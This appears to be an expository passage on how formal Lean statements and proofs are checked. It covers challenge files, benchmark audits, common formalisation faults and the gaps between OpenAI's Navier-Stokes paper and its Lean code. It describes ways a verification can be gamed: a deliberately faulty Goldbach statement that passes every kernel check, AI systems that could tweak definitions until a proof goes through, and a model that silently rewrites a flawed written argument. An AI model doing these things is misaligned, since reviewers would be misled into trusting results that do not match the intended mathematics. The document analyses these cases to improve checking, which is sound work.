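Experts have checked these lines closely. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, from a website written by an AI model, recounts the history of the clause `s ≠ 1`. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns it one, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first version of the statement lacked the clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false, because 1 would have counted as a zero with the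 wrong real part. Since the value isn't 0, the clause makes no difference, and Lean can prove the two versions equivalent.

With this definition in the library, the challenge file needs only two lines:

```
import Mathlib
theorem claimed : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

The rest of the standard would specify a Mathlib commit, Lean's three usual axioms, Lean's type theory, two or more kernels with their versions, and limits on time and memory.

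When somebody submits a proof, the page first builds it with the named version of Mathlib. Code written for a different version may fail to build, and the author then has to update it, but this failure is not evidence against the mathematics. The page next compares the submission with the challenge, because the author may have written a new definition and called it the Riemann hypothesis, or may have defined the statement without proving it. The Lean community's guide warns about the second mistake.

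The page then covers the axioms. An author might have assumed a published theorem as an axiom. Rute was willing to consider such proofs but thought every extra axiom made a proof twice as hard to trust. If the standard allows only the usual three axioms, such a proof fails, and the two sides needn't argue about whether the published theorem is right.

If the kernels then accept the proof, a number theorist who still doubts the result would have to find a flaw in the logic, an error that all the kernels share, or a problem with the meaning of the definition or the parts of Mathlib it builds on.

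| Symptom | Entry to examine | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The proof does not compile | Library version, then the proof itself | Anyone who rebuilds it at the named commit |
| The theorem differs from the challenge | Formal statement | Comparator, or the proposer by proving the exact statement |
| The proof uses an extra axiom | Allowed axioms | A program finds it, and the two sides decide whether to admit it |
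| One checker accepts and another rejects | Checkers | Their developers, by examining the step where they differ |
| A checker stops without a verdict | Resource limits or checker version | Anyone with a bigger machine or a newer version |
| Nobody can prove the statement or its negation | Logic | Logicians, if they can show that it is independent |
| Somebody denies that the statement means the informal claim | Formal statement | Mathematicians in the field, with a Lean expert |

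Software can already distinguish some of these cases. Axiom's verify_proof gives separate error messages for a missing theorem, a changed statement, an axiom outside the allowed set and an unfinished proof. No program can settle the case in the last row. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the Lean community's guide requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim, which can be difficult. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In November 2026, Buzzard wrote on Xena that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

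Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines, too long to paste into a text box, but the same arrangement worked. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools matched it to the theorem Alpöge had proved. Sutherland also published a hash of the exported challenge, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It matched one that another group had published, so both could be sure they were using the same 351-megabyte file.

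### Targets that exist before the proofs

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the largest effort to prepare such targets, a public collection that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. The collection has 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. The rest are solved problems and simpler statements that test the definitions. Each open conjecture appears with an explanation in ordinary language and a blank proof.

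The statements were written before the proofs, so nobody could tailor them to a proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomial maps, formal proofs using the existing statement confirmed it. The same happened with the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, it also used a statement from the collection, changing only the imports, labels and notation.

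A statement fixed in advance can still be wrong. The collection's version of Erdős problem 124 had an unintended extra assumption, which the AI prover that solved it happened not to need. By 2026, contributors had corrected 291 faulty statements.

Rute was also wary of using the collection for challenge files because many of its statements import definitions from outside Mathlib. Anyone who accepts such a challenge file has to trust those definitions too. Joseph Myers counted more than 4,000 lines of them in December 2025 and argued that they should move into Mathlib, where reviewers would examine them. The collection's maintainers do send them there, but the directory that holds them has also kept gaining new material and now has 251 files.

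lean-eval, the benchmark behind Lean's public leaderboard, turns each target into a complete project with most of the standard already filled in. Problem authors write a statement once, and a tool generates a folder that contains the challenge file, the comparator settings and the exact commit of every library. The solver may edit only the submission file and its helper files. A fixed file connects the solver's theorem to the challenge, and both Lean's own kernel and nanoda, an independent one written in Rust, must accept the result. Solvers may use certain extra libraries in their proofs, but authors may not use those libraries in statements. This is a sensible distinction, because the kernels recheck every proof in a library but can't tell whether its definitions mean what their names suggest.

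### Metamath Zero

Lean needed these tools because it normally keeps statements and proofs in the same file, where code from the proof can affect how the statement reads. In the December discussion, Niels Voss recommended looking at Metamath Zero, a proof system that Mario Carneiro designed for hostile conditions from the beginning.

In *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019), the proposer supplies a human-readable specification, which contains the axioms and the theorems to prove, and a binary file of proofs. A small verifier reads both files and reports success if the proofs establish the theorems in the specification. It treats the proof file as possibly malicious, and runs as a separate program so that bugs in the proof-writing software can't affect it. The user has to trust the verifier and the specification, and that the screen shows the specification faithfully and the reader understands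 it.

Metamath Zero has no built-in mathematical foundation. The axioms come in the specification, so one file fixes the statement, the allowed axioms and most of the logic. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) reports that this lets the developers of Carnap, a platform for teaching logic, support a new logic by declaring its symbols and axioms, without changing the verifier.

Metamath Zero requires a longer specification for advanced mathematics. A specification of the Riemann hypothesis would have to build up the complex numbers and the zeta function from the axioms, while the Lean challenge file imports them from Mathlib in one line. The Metamath Zero specification puts everything the statement depends on in one place, but a person still has to read it or trust someone who has.

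### Problems that ask for an answer

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the minimum number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. *Formal Conjectures* states it as an equation between that minimum and a blank, *answer*. The solver fills in the blank along with the proof, so part of a statement that was supposed to be fixed in advance is left open. A solver could fill the blank with "the minimum number of colours", and comparator would accept it.

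For a yes-or-no question, the newer version of *Formal Conjectures* states the claim itself instead of leaving a blank for the answer, and a solver can either prove or disprove the claim. If the answer is a whole number, the two sides can require it to be written in ordinary digits.

It is harder to agree in advance on what counts as an answer when a problem asks for a formula. If the problem is to find the sum of the first n whole numbers, everyone accepts n(n + 1)/2 and rejects a restatement of the problem. But a solver to a harder problem might offer a recursive rule or a shorter sum, and mathematicians disagree about whether these count. Axiom's documentation describes the meaning of "closed form" as ambiguous, and Axiom does not try to check it. The best the two sides can do is agree on a judge beforehand. *Formal Conjectures* keeps the answer in a separate definition, so a judge can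 read it without looking at the proof.

### When the library changes

A standard tied to one version of Mathlib gradually goes out of date, and solvers want to use newer theorems. But updating Mathlib can change what a statement means or add a theorem that makes the problem easy. *Formal Conjectures* therefore publishes snapshots with names such as `bench-v1-lean4.29.0`, where `bench-v1` identifies the set of problems and `lean4.29.0` the version of Lean. The maintainers never edit a snapshot, and put corrections into the next numbered set.

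lean-eval supports several versions of Lean and Mathlib at once, and records the exact versions behind each result so that others can repeat the check. Its automatic tests confirm that a problem compiles on every version it is meant to support. They don't compare what the statement means from one version to the next.

This gap already affects the Riemann hypothesis. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic published a shorter version of the proof, built on a different Mathlib commit. Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis reads the same in both commits, but Sutherland found differences in some of the definitions it depends on, and wrote that he hadn't formally checked whether the two versions were equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled the same 32 theorems about the statement against both commits, and all of them passed. That makes an important difference unlikely, though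 it doesn't prove the two statements equivalent.

An update to Lean can also change which axioms a proof uses, even when the proof's text stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-theorem file that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35 and three in Lean 4.36. The theorem relies on a basic fact about equality between natural numbers, which Lean looks up automatically. The newer release finds a different proof of that fact that uses the axiom of choice. Most standards allow choice, so the change wouldn't affect them, but under a standard that excluded it, the file would pass in Lean 4.35 and fail in Lean 4.36.

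The website found eight such theorems among its 26 Lean files, and two other files no longer compiled. It had published 25 sets of instructions for rechecking the files, but only one specified a Lean version.

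## How formal statements go wrong and how the errors are found

Agreeing on a formal statement before anyone submits a proof stops the proposer from changing it, but the statement may already be wrong. The same few faults cause most errors, and the audit of Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues includes short examples of each.

### The common faults

Sometimes the author leaves out a condition. One textbook exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup that is as large as possible among those whose size is a power of p. One Lean version assumes that G is a group with 312 elements and asks for a proof of this:

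```
∃ (p : ℕ) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal
```

The formal statement doesn't require p to be prime, so a prover can choose p = 1. The only subgroup whose size is a power of 1 contains only the identity element. That subgroup is normal in every group, so the proof is trivial and doesn't depend on the number 312.

A missing condition can also make a statement false. One competition problem in the benchmark CombiBench is to prove that, given 997 points in the plane, the midpoints between pairs of them include at least 1,991 different points. The first Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint.

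Another fault is to use the wrong kind of number. An exercise in the benchmark FormalMath concerns two sets, M and N. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1, so M is strictly inside N. The Lean version does the arithmetic in ℕ, the natural numbers:

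```
{x : ℕ | ∃ a : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ x = a^2 + 1} ⊂
{x : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ x = b^2 - 4 * b + 5}
```

ℕ has no negative numbers, and Lean gives any subtraction that would go below zero the value 0. So 2 − 3 = 0, and small values of b go wrong:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in ℕ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, N therefore starts 5, 10, 17, while M starts 2, 5, 10. N is now a subset of M, the reverse of what the exercise claims, and the theorem is false.

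Subtraction behaves this way, and Lean's zeta function has a value at 1, because Lean functions must return a value for every input. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative real number. These conventions don't create contradictions, because library theorems that would fail for such inputs include conditions that exclude them. For example, the theorem that (a / b) × b = a requires b to be non-zero. Division in ℕ also rounds down. One benchmark problem asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, but in ℕ it becomes 9, because 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9.

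Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem empty. A problem about infinite repeating words in CombiBench assumes that N is the word's shortest period, meaning the smallest shift that leaves the word unchanged. An early Lean version expressed this with two hypotheses:

```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The second line requires that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by 0 places always leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period in Lean. No word satisfies these hypotheses, so a model can derive a contradiction from them and prove the theorem in a few lines without solving the intended problem. Requiring N' to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

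Formal statements can also omit part of the original problem. In a 1983 Olympiad problem, the solver must prove that a certain expression in the sides of a triangle is never negative, and then find when it equals zero. Several versions of the benchmark miniF2F include only the inequality. In a corrected version from the company Harmonic, d stands for the expression and the conclusion is `0 ≤ d ∧ (d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c))`, so the prover must also show that d is zero exactly when all three sides are equal.

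The correction log of *Formal Conjectures* indicates how common each fault is. Of the 291 faulty statements that contributors have fixed, 140 misrepresented the source, for instance through a missing hypothesis or a wrong "for all". Another 103 came from misunderstanding how Lean represents numbers and operations, and nine from its syntax, such as a misplaced bracket. The other 39 came from the informal text, which left a convention unstated or contained an error. Attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that the original question needed several more conditions, and the maintainer of the Erdős problems website rewrote it.

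### Fermat and Goldbach

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, described earlier, is false because ℕ includes zero. It fails for more than a = b = c = 0. For any b, 0ⁿ + bⁿ = bⁿ, so there are infinitely many counterexamples. The repair is to require a and b to be positive:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement doesn't need to add that c is positive, because the sum of two positive numbers can't be 0. A program that tries small numbers will refute the original version immediately.

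Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made a mistake of the opposite kind, one that leaves the statement true and easy to prove. His subject was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In outline, the statement he submitted was:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 6 → Even n →
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
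    (p + q) - n = 0
```

A faithful version would end with `p + q = n` instead of `p + q - n = 0`. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but in ℕ the difference is also 0 whenever p + q is smaller than n. For n = 20, the primes 7 and 13 pass because they add up to 20, but 3 and 3 also pass because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0 rather than −14. The pair (3, 3) passes for every even number from 6 upwards, so the "proof of Goldbach" uses it every time.

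Karazoupis submitted this theorem to Comparator Live, which runs Lean's comparator tool. All six kernel checks correctly accepted it, because the theorem is true and its proof uses no extra axioms. He then tested the pair with exact integer arithmetic on 999,998 even numbers, and its sum was correct only for 6. Running more kernels would not have helped, but a challenge file written by someone else, with `p + q = n` in it, would have exposed the substitution.

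### The 2026 benchmark audit

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several circulate in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with about 10,000 problems in total. It produced 4,833 findings, including 398 mechanically certified faults.

The checkers examine each statement after Lean has elaborated it. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b in ℕ, it uses Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove b ≤ a from the theorem's hypotheses, and reports the subtraction only if the tactics fail. For a division, the tactics must prove that the divisor isn't zero. Another checker looks for counterexamples among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and another tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses.

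Of the 398 certified findings, 199 are the uses of an axiom or `sorry` in ProverBench mentioned earlier, and 79 are counterexamples. Most of the uncertified findings are warnings about possible errors, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction in ℕ. Since one faulty problem can appear in several variants and trigger several checkers, the totals don't give an error rate.

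Many warnings are false alarms. A condition such as "b is positive" may be part of the definition of b's type, where the tactics don't find it. The team labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 13 were false. They also had the language model GPT-5.2 review a batch of 427 warnings, which it cut to 277. They report that no known real fault disappeared. But the same model had dismissed seven real faults in the hand-labelled set, so the cut may well have removed others nobody knew about.

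Faulty statements can make provers' scores too low or too high. The team ran two provers on 20 problems that its checkers had proved defective. Neither solved any, because the statements were impossible to prove. After the team corrected them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Other corrections lowered scores by restoring difficulty that the original statements had lost. The provers the team tested did worse on ProofNet#, a human-corrected edition of ProofNet, than on the original. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't mean the problems are sound.

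*Formal Conjectures* reports that a later audit of a fixed set of 100 problems found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had slightly different meanings but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the last three could give a prover unearned credit.

### What lies beneath a short statement

All these faults are visible to someone who reads a few lines of Lean carefully. Research mathematics is harder to check because of the definitions beneath the statement, and the best example is the classification of finite simple groups. van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, presented a Lean version of the statement that fits on a slide. For any finite simple group G, it has this conclusion, shown with comments added:

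```
is_cyclic_of_prime_order G ∨     -- p rotations, for a prime p
is_simple_alternating_group G ∨  -- half the reorderings of 5+ symbols
is_of_lie_type G ∨
is_sporadic_group G
```

The classification of finite simple groups is easy to outline, since every such group is of one of four kinds. But a formal statement of the theorem needs an exact definition of every group it names. These include sixteen infinite families of groups "of Lie type" and 26 sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

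Axiom proved its own version in October 2026. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the proof at 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents produced in 24 days. Its definitions are in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and maintain following plans that people review. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library. Buzzard's figure on Xena of about 5,600 lines excludes everything that doesn't affect the statement's meaning.

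The Hodge conjecture depends on even more. Buzzard (2019) asked in *The Hodge Conjecture* how far Lean was from being able to state it, and Sébastien Gouëzel replied that it was quite far because the library had no cohomology, which is basic to the subject. By November 2026 a statement existed, but Mathlib still lacked some of the concepts it needed, including the cycle class map, which connects geometric shapes with cohomology. The 10,000 extra lines supply the missing concepts, but no Mathlib reviewer had approved them.

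Software can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about Brownian motion that depends on 227 definitions and other declarations. A tool called Lean Compass picks out the 14 that a reviewer needs to read. Another solution is to avoid statements that depend on many definitions outside Mathlib. Problems submitted to Lean's public leaderboard should need at most about a page of them.

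### Proving facts about a definition

One way to test a definition without trusting the person who wrote it is to prove statements that should hold if the definition is correct. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 small test statements, nearly all with proofs, and another 608 that establish general properties of new definitions.

Its first definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd contained an error that such tests can catch. The definition required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, as in ordinary algebra, the coefficients beyond the highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. Anyone who had tried to prove that x + 1 met it would have found the error at once. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the highest power.

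Automatic provers can run a similar test on whole statements by trying to prove and disprove them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly does this across the collection, and most of the results reveal a faulty statement when people inspect them. An unexpectedly easy proof of a famous conjecture is also a warning sign. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the AI solution of Erdős problem 124 as an example, describing it as a trivial proof of something weaker than Erdős intended. The *Formal Conjectures* team judges this solution more favourably because the proof never used the faulty assumption.

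### Proving two versions equivalent

If two people formalise a claim separately and Lean proves their versions equivalent, an error that only one of them made is unlikely to remain. *ITPEval* (2026) describes a common procedure in which a program assumes the first statement as a theorem and tries to prove the second from it, then does the reverse. Both attempts must succeed.

An equivalence proof may not show that two formal statements mean the same thing, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent. *SemantEq* (2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Mathlib proves both, so a prover can derive either from the other by ignoring the assumption. A powerful prover makes an equivalence test too easy to pass, and a weak one fails good translations. *SemantEq* therefore has programs inspect the proof term to see whether the proof depends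 on the other statement. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) similarly counts an equivalence only if the proof in each direction uses its hypothesis. The problem hardly arises for an open conjecture, because nobody can prove either version outright.

Equivalence proofs can also reveal reviewers' mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* found that, of 54 Lean translations reviewers had rejected, four could be proved equivalent in Lean to translations that human reviewers had accepted for the same problem.

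### Back-translation and AI reviewers

Equivalence proofs require a second formal version of the statement. If only the informal text exists, a language model can translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and a second model can compare the translation with the original text. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) first removes the comments from the Lean code, since a comment that repeats the original claim would let the first model copy it instead of translating the code.

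Back-translation can hide errors such as Karazoupis's, because a translator that reads `(p + q) - n = 0` may write "p plus q equals n", as most mathematicians would. *Beyond LLM Judge* therefore adds a numerical check and a search for empty theorems. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, uses two panels of AI jurors. One compares the original problem with the back-translation and never sees the Lean code. The other reads the code and looks for contradictory assumptions and trivial solutions, such as the pair (3, 3). Each panel has three jurors from each of two model families, and a statement passes only if at least two from each family approve it on both panels. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) similarly uses two reviewers. One compares the statement with its source clause by clause, and the other tries to prove or refute it through a loophole.

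AI reviewers are improving but still not reliable enough to decide alone. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems and asked about each of six error types separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its error reports were correct. Some of the incorrect reports may have described real errors but assigned them the wrong type.

Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on 197 statements from 18 real Lean projects, with the relevant definitions supplied. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the statements correctly and got about 34 wrong. It scored 0.844 on a measure that combines the share of faulty statements it flagged with the share of flagged statements that were faulty. Since 110 of the 197 statements were faulty, a reviewer that rejected everything would score about 0.72. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote most of the reference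 answers, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about. GPT-6.1 Sol might therefore miss some of the same errors that the reference answers miss.

### Human reading

Most projects still leave the final decision to people. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has formalised, carries a notice that the kernel has checked the code but people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful. Testa (2026) finds in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that people quickly notice when a definition drifts from its intended meaning, while AI agents are less aware of the context. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), an AI system looked for errors in each statement and people reviewed its suggestions. This division of work is sensible because such systems raise many false alarms.

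*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a more thorough review. The team kept the final statements in separate files from the proofs, so reviewers could judge each statement without following an agent's proof of it. They read every statement twice, the second time in the form Lean's elaborator produced from the source text, which shows parameters and assumptions that the source leaves implicit.

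Human review doesn't catch every error either. Experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to *Formal Conjectures*, and outside experts audited the first set before its release. Contributors have still had to fix 291 statements.

Auditors can make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a ProofNet exercise for omitting the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential, but the result also holds in infinite dimensions. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and has the same image under the map as the whole space. Any complement of the null space will do, and the axiom of choice guarantees that one exists. The Lean statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's, and proving it also proves the exercise. The two sides can settle in the checking standard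 whether to count the added generality as a fault. Qiu and colleagues do, because they treat a stronger statement as unfaithful.

### A successful proof as evidence

Buzzard wrote on Xena that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement of the classification is that Axiom's system proved it. If somebody had defined one of the 26 sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, because that group would fit none of the four kinds, and the proof would have failed. Nearly every random slip in the 26 definitions would have this effect, so Buzzard's argument is strong against honest mistakes.

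A successful proof is a much weaker check against definitions that include too much than against those that include too little. If the list of sporadic groups contained a 27th group that wasn't simple, the classification theorem would still be true and the same proof would work. In the extreme case, a definition of "sporadic" that applied to every group would make the theorem trivial. The Goldbach demonstration has this kind of fault, and its successful proof is no evidence that the statement is right.

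A proof that everything on the list belongs there would catch an overgenerous list. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proves that they are simple and have the right number of elements. The Monster, the largest sporadic group, is not among the fifteen. Höhn's work supports Axiom's statement only if somebody also proves that the groups in the two libraries are the same.

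The argument also depends on whether the definitions were fixed before the proof began. An AI system that can adjust a definition whenever the proof gets stuck may end up with one that makes the proof work but doesn't match the intended mathematics. This kind of evidence doesn't exist yet for the Hodge conjecture, because nobody has proved or refuted it. Confidence in those 10,000 lines therefore has to come from reading them and testing the definitions.

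## When the written paper and the formal proof differ

AI labs often announce a new theorem with both a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a formal proof. The proof checker verifies only the formal proof. If the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the checker's acceptance establishes that the theorem is true. The paper may use a different argument, though, and that argument may be wrong.

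The two documents can also differ greatly in quality. In September 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released three AI-assisted papers on fluid equations, about two weeks after Lean accepted their proof for one of them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Buckmaster apologized for one of the papers and wrote that it "can only be described as AI slop".

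### A wrong argument and a correct Lean proof

*Autoformalisation* is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that people use the word for two tasks. The first is to produce any formal proof that Lean accepts, given a correct formal statement and a written proof. The second is to translate the whole text so that every definition, lemma and step keeps its meaning. Only the second tests the written argument, and it is much harder.

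The simplest example is the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the accompanying written proof makes two errors. It factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0, p(x) is 1 and the product is −1. It then says that both factors are non-negative for such x, but x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)².

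They gave the wrong proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write this argument in Lean, in code that compiles. The model returned a correct proof with the right factorisation. Such a proof needs only a few lines:

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x + 1) * (x - 1)^2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (by linarith) (sq_nonneg (x - 1))
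```

The tactic `ring` checks the factorisation by multiplying out the brackets. It would fail on the factorisation in the written proof, so the model had to change the argument to produce code that compiles. Someone who hears only that Lean accepted the proof won't learn that the written version is wrong.

A formal proof can also use a different argument when the written one is correct. In another example, a written proof shows that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. It first changes coordinates to make A diagonal. The model's Lean proof skips that step and writes the trace as the sum of the squares of A's entries.

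These changes arise because the AI revises its code until Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, and Lean doesn't compare the proof's steps with the paper's. This is fine for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a referee has to judge the paper itself, and a mathematician may want to reuse one of its lemmas, so both need to know more than whether the theorem is true.

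### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with friction flows. In a simplified form they are:

```
∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f
div u = 0
```

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, Δu the effect of friction, and f an external force such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. For decades nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could *blow up*, meaning its speed grows without bound in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

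On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a fluid starting at rest and acted on by a smooth force can blow up while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

People then disputed whether the Lean code matches the paper, whether the Lean theorem is the Clay Institute's problem, and whether the Clay Institute's wording captured what experts wanted to know. Formal checking shows that the Lean theorem is true. This mostly settles the second dispute, because people only have to compare the theorem's statement with the Clay Institute's. Formal checking can't settle the other two.

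### The paper's lemmas and the Lean code

Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in OpenAI's paper with the closest matches in its Lean code. Equation (8.19) of the paper concerns a smooth function F on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. An operator N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes this. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest value that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are then:

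```
Paper:  ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
Lean:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅
```

The constants C and K depend on m but not on F. The paper's version is stronger because it bounds the same quantity using one fewer derivative.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in the calculation. Both versions break F into waves, one for each pair of whole-number frequencies, and add up the waves' contributions to N⁻¹F. Here s is 1 plus the size of a wave's frequency. Each derivative of F that the proof can use makes the waves shrink faster by one power of s as s grows. Applying N⁻¹ can undo one power of this decay, and taking m derivatives of the result undoes m more. In two dimensions, the sum is finite if the contributions still shrink faster than s⁻².

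| | Paper | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of s from the derivatives of F | m + 4 | m + 5 |
| Powers lost to N⁻¹ | 1 | 1 |
| Powers lost to m derivatives | m | m |
| What remains to add up | s⁻³ | s⁻⁴ |

Both sums are finite. The Lean code uses a general lemma that always leaves s⁻⁴, which is more than the code needs. The paper's calculation is standard and appears to be right, so this mismatch isn't evidence of a mistake. Still, Lean has checked only the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues found the same five-derivative requirement in other parts of the code, which suggests the theorem doesn't need the sharper estimate.

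The other estimate, equation (10.19), belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Let w be the difference between their velocities. The proof looks at w inside a ball of radius R and needs to bound the effect of the pressure near the ball's edge. In the two bounds below, A measures how steeply w varies in that region, B measures how large w is, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R:

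```
Paper:  (C/R) · [(B + 1) · B^(1/2) + R^(-3/4) · B^(3/4)]
Lean:   C · [(B^(1/2) + 1) · (A/R + 1/R²) + R^(-7/4) · B^(3/4)]
```

The last terms agree once you multiply out the paper's factor of 1/R. The rest differs because the Lean bound involves A and the paper's doesn't. Bastounis and colleagues trace this to a different argument. Both proofs recover the pressure from the velocity with operations called Riesz transforms. The paper cites a known theorem about how these operations behave in one family of functions. The Lean proof uses another family, where the necessary fact is easy to prove, but this requires an extra derivative, which produces A. The AI may have taken this route because a formal proof can't cite a theorem that nobody has formalised.

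Neither bound follows directly from the other. The Lean version is stronger in one respect because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at "almost every" moment, a technical phrase that allows negligible exceptions.

Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passage worried them, and it reported the differences between the paper and the formal proof in a little over three minutes each time. Checking its answers by hand took much longer. They expect similar mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but they haven't examined it closely.

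They conclude that OpenAI's paper needs the same refereeing as any other paper, and their two examples are enough to support that. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. But they go too far when they add that the process may offer no confidence in the written argument, because the Lean proof rules out a false conclusion, and a lemma that Lean has proved in a slightly weaker form is less likely to be badly wrong.

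OpenAI describes its repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" the papers. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* made the stronger claim that the code is "a formalisation of the argument". The mismatches refute that claim, but they refute OpenAI's description only if "results" includes every lemma.

Mathematicians have also been working through the written proof. Lei and Ren (2026) give a self-contained proof of the same result in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, which follows an earlier two-part exposition of OpenAI's construction. They keep two of the construction's main ideas but replace its long series of corrections with a different method and drop several stages. Their proof is good evidence that the strategy works, but it is not a line-by-line check of OpenAI's paper.

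A checking standard could cover lemmas as well as the main theorem. If a challenge file had contained equation (8.19) with m + 4, OpenAI would have had to prove that version or correct the paper. But someone would need to write and review a formal statement for every important lemma, and the paper and the formal proof could still differ in the steps between lemmas.

### The Lean theorem and the Clay Institute's wording

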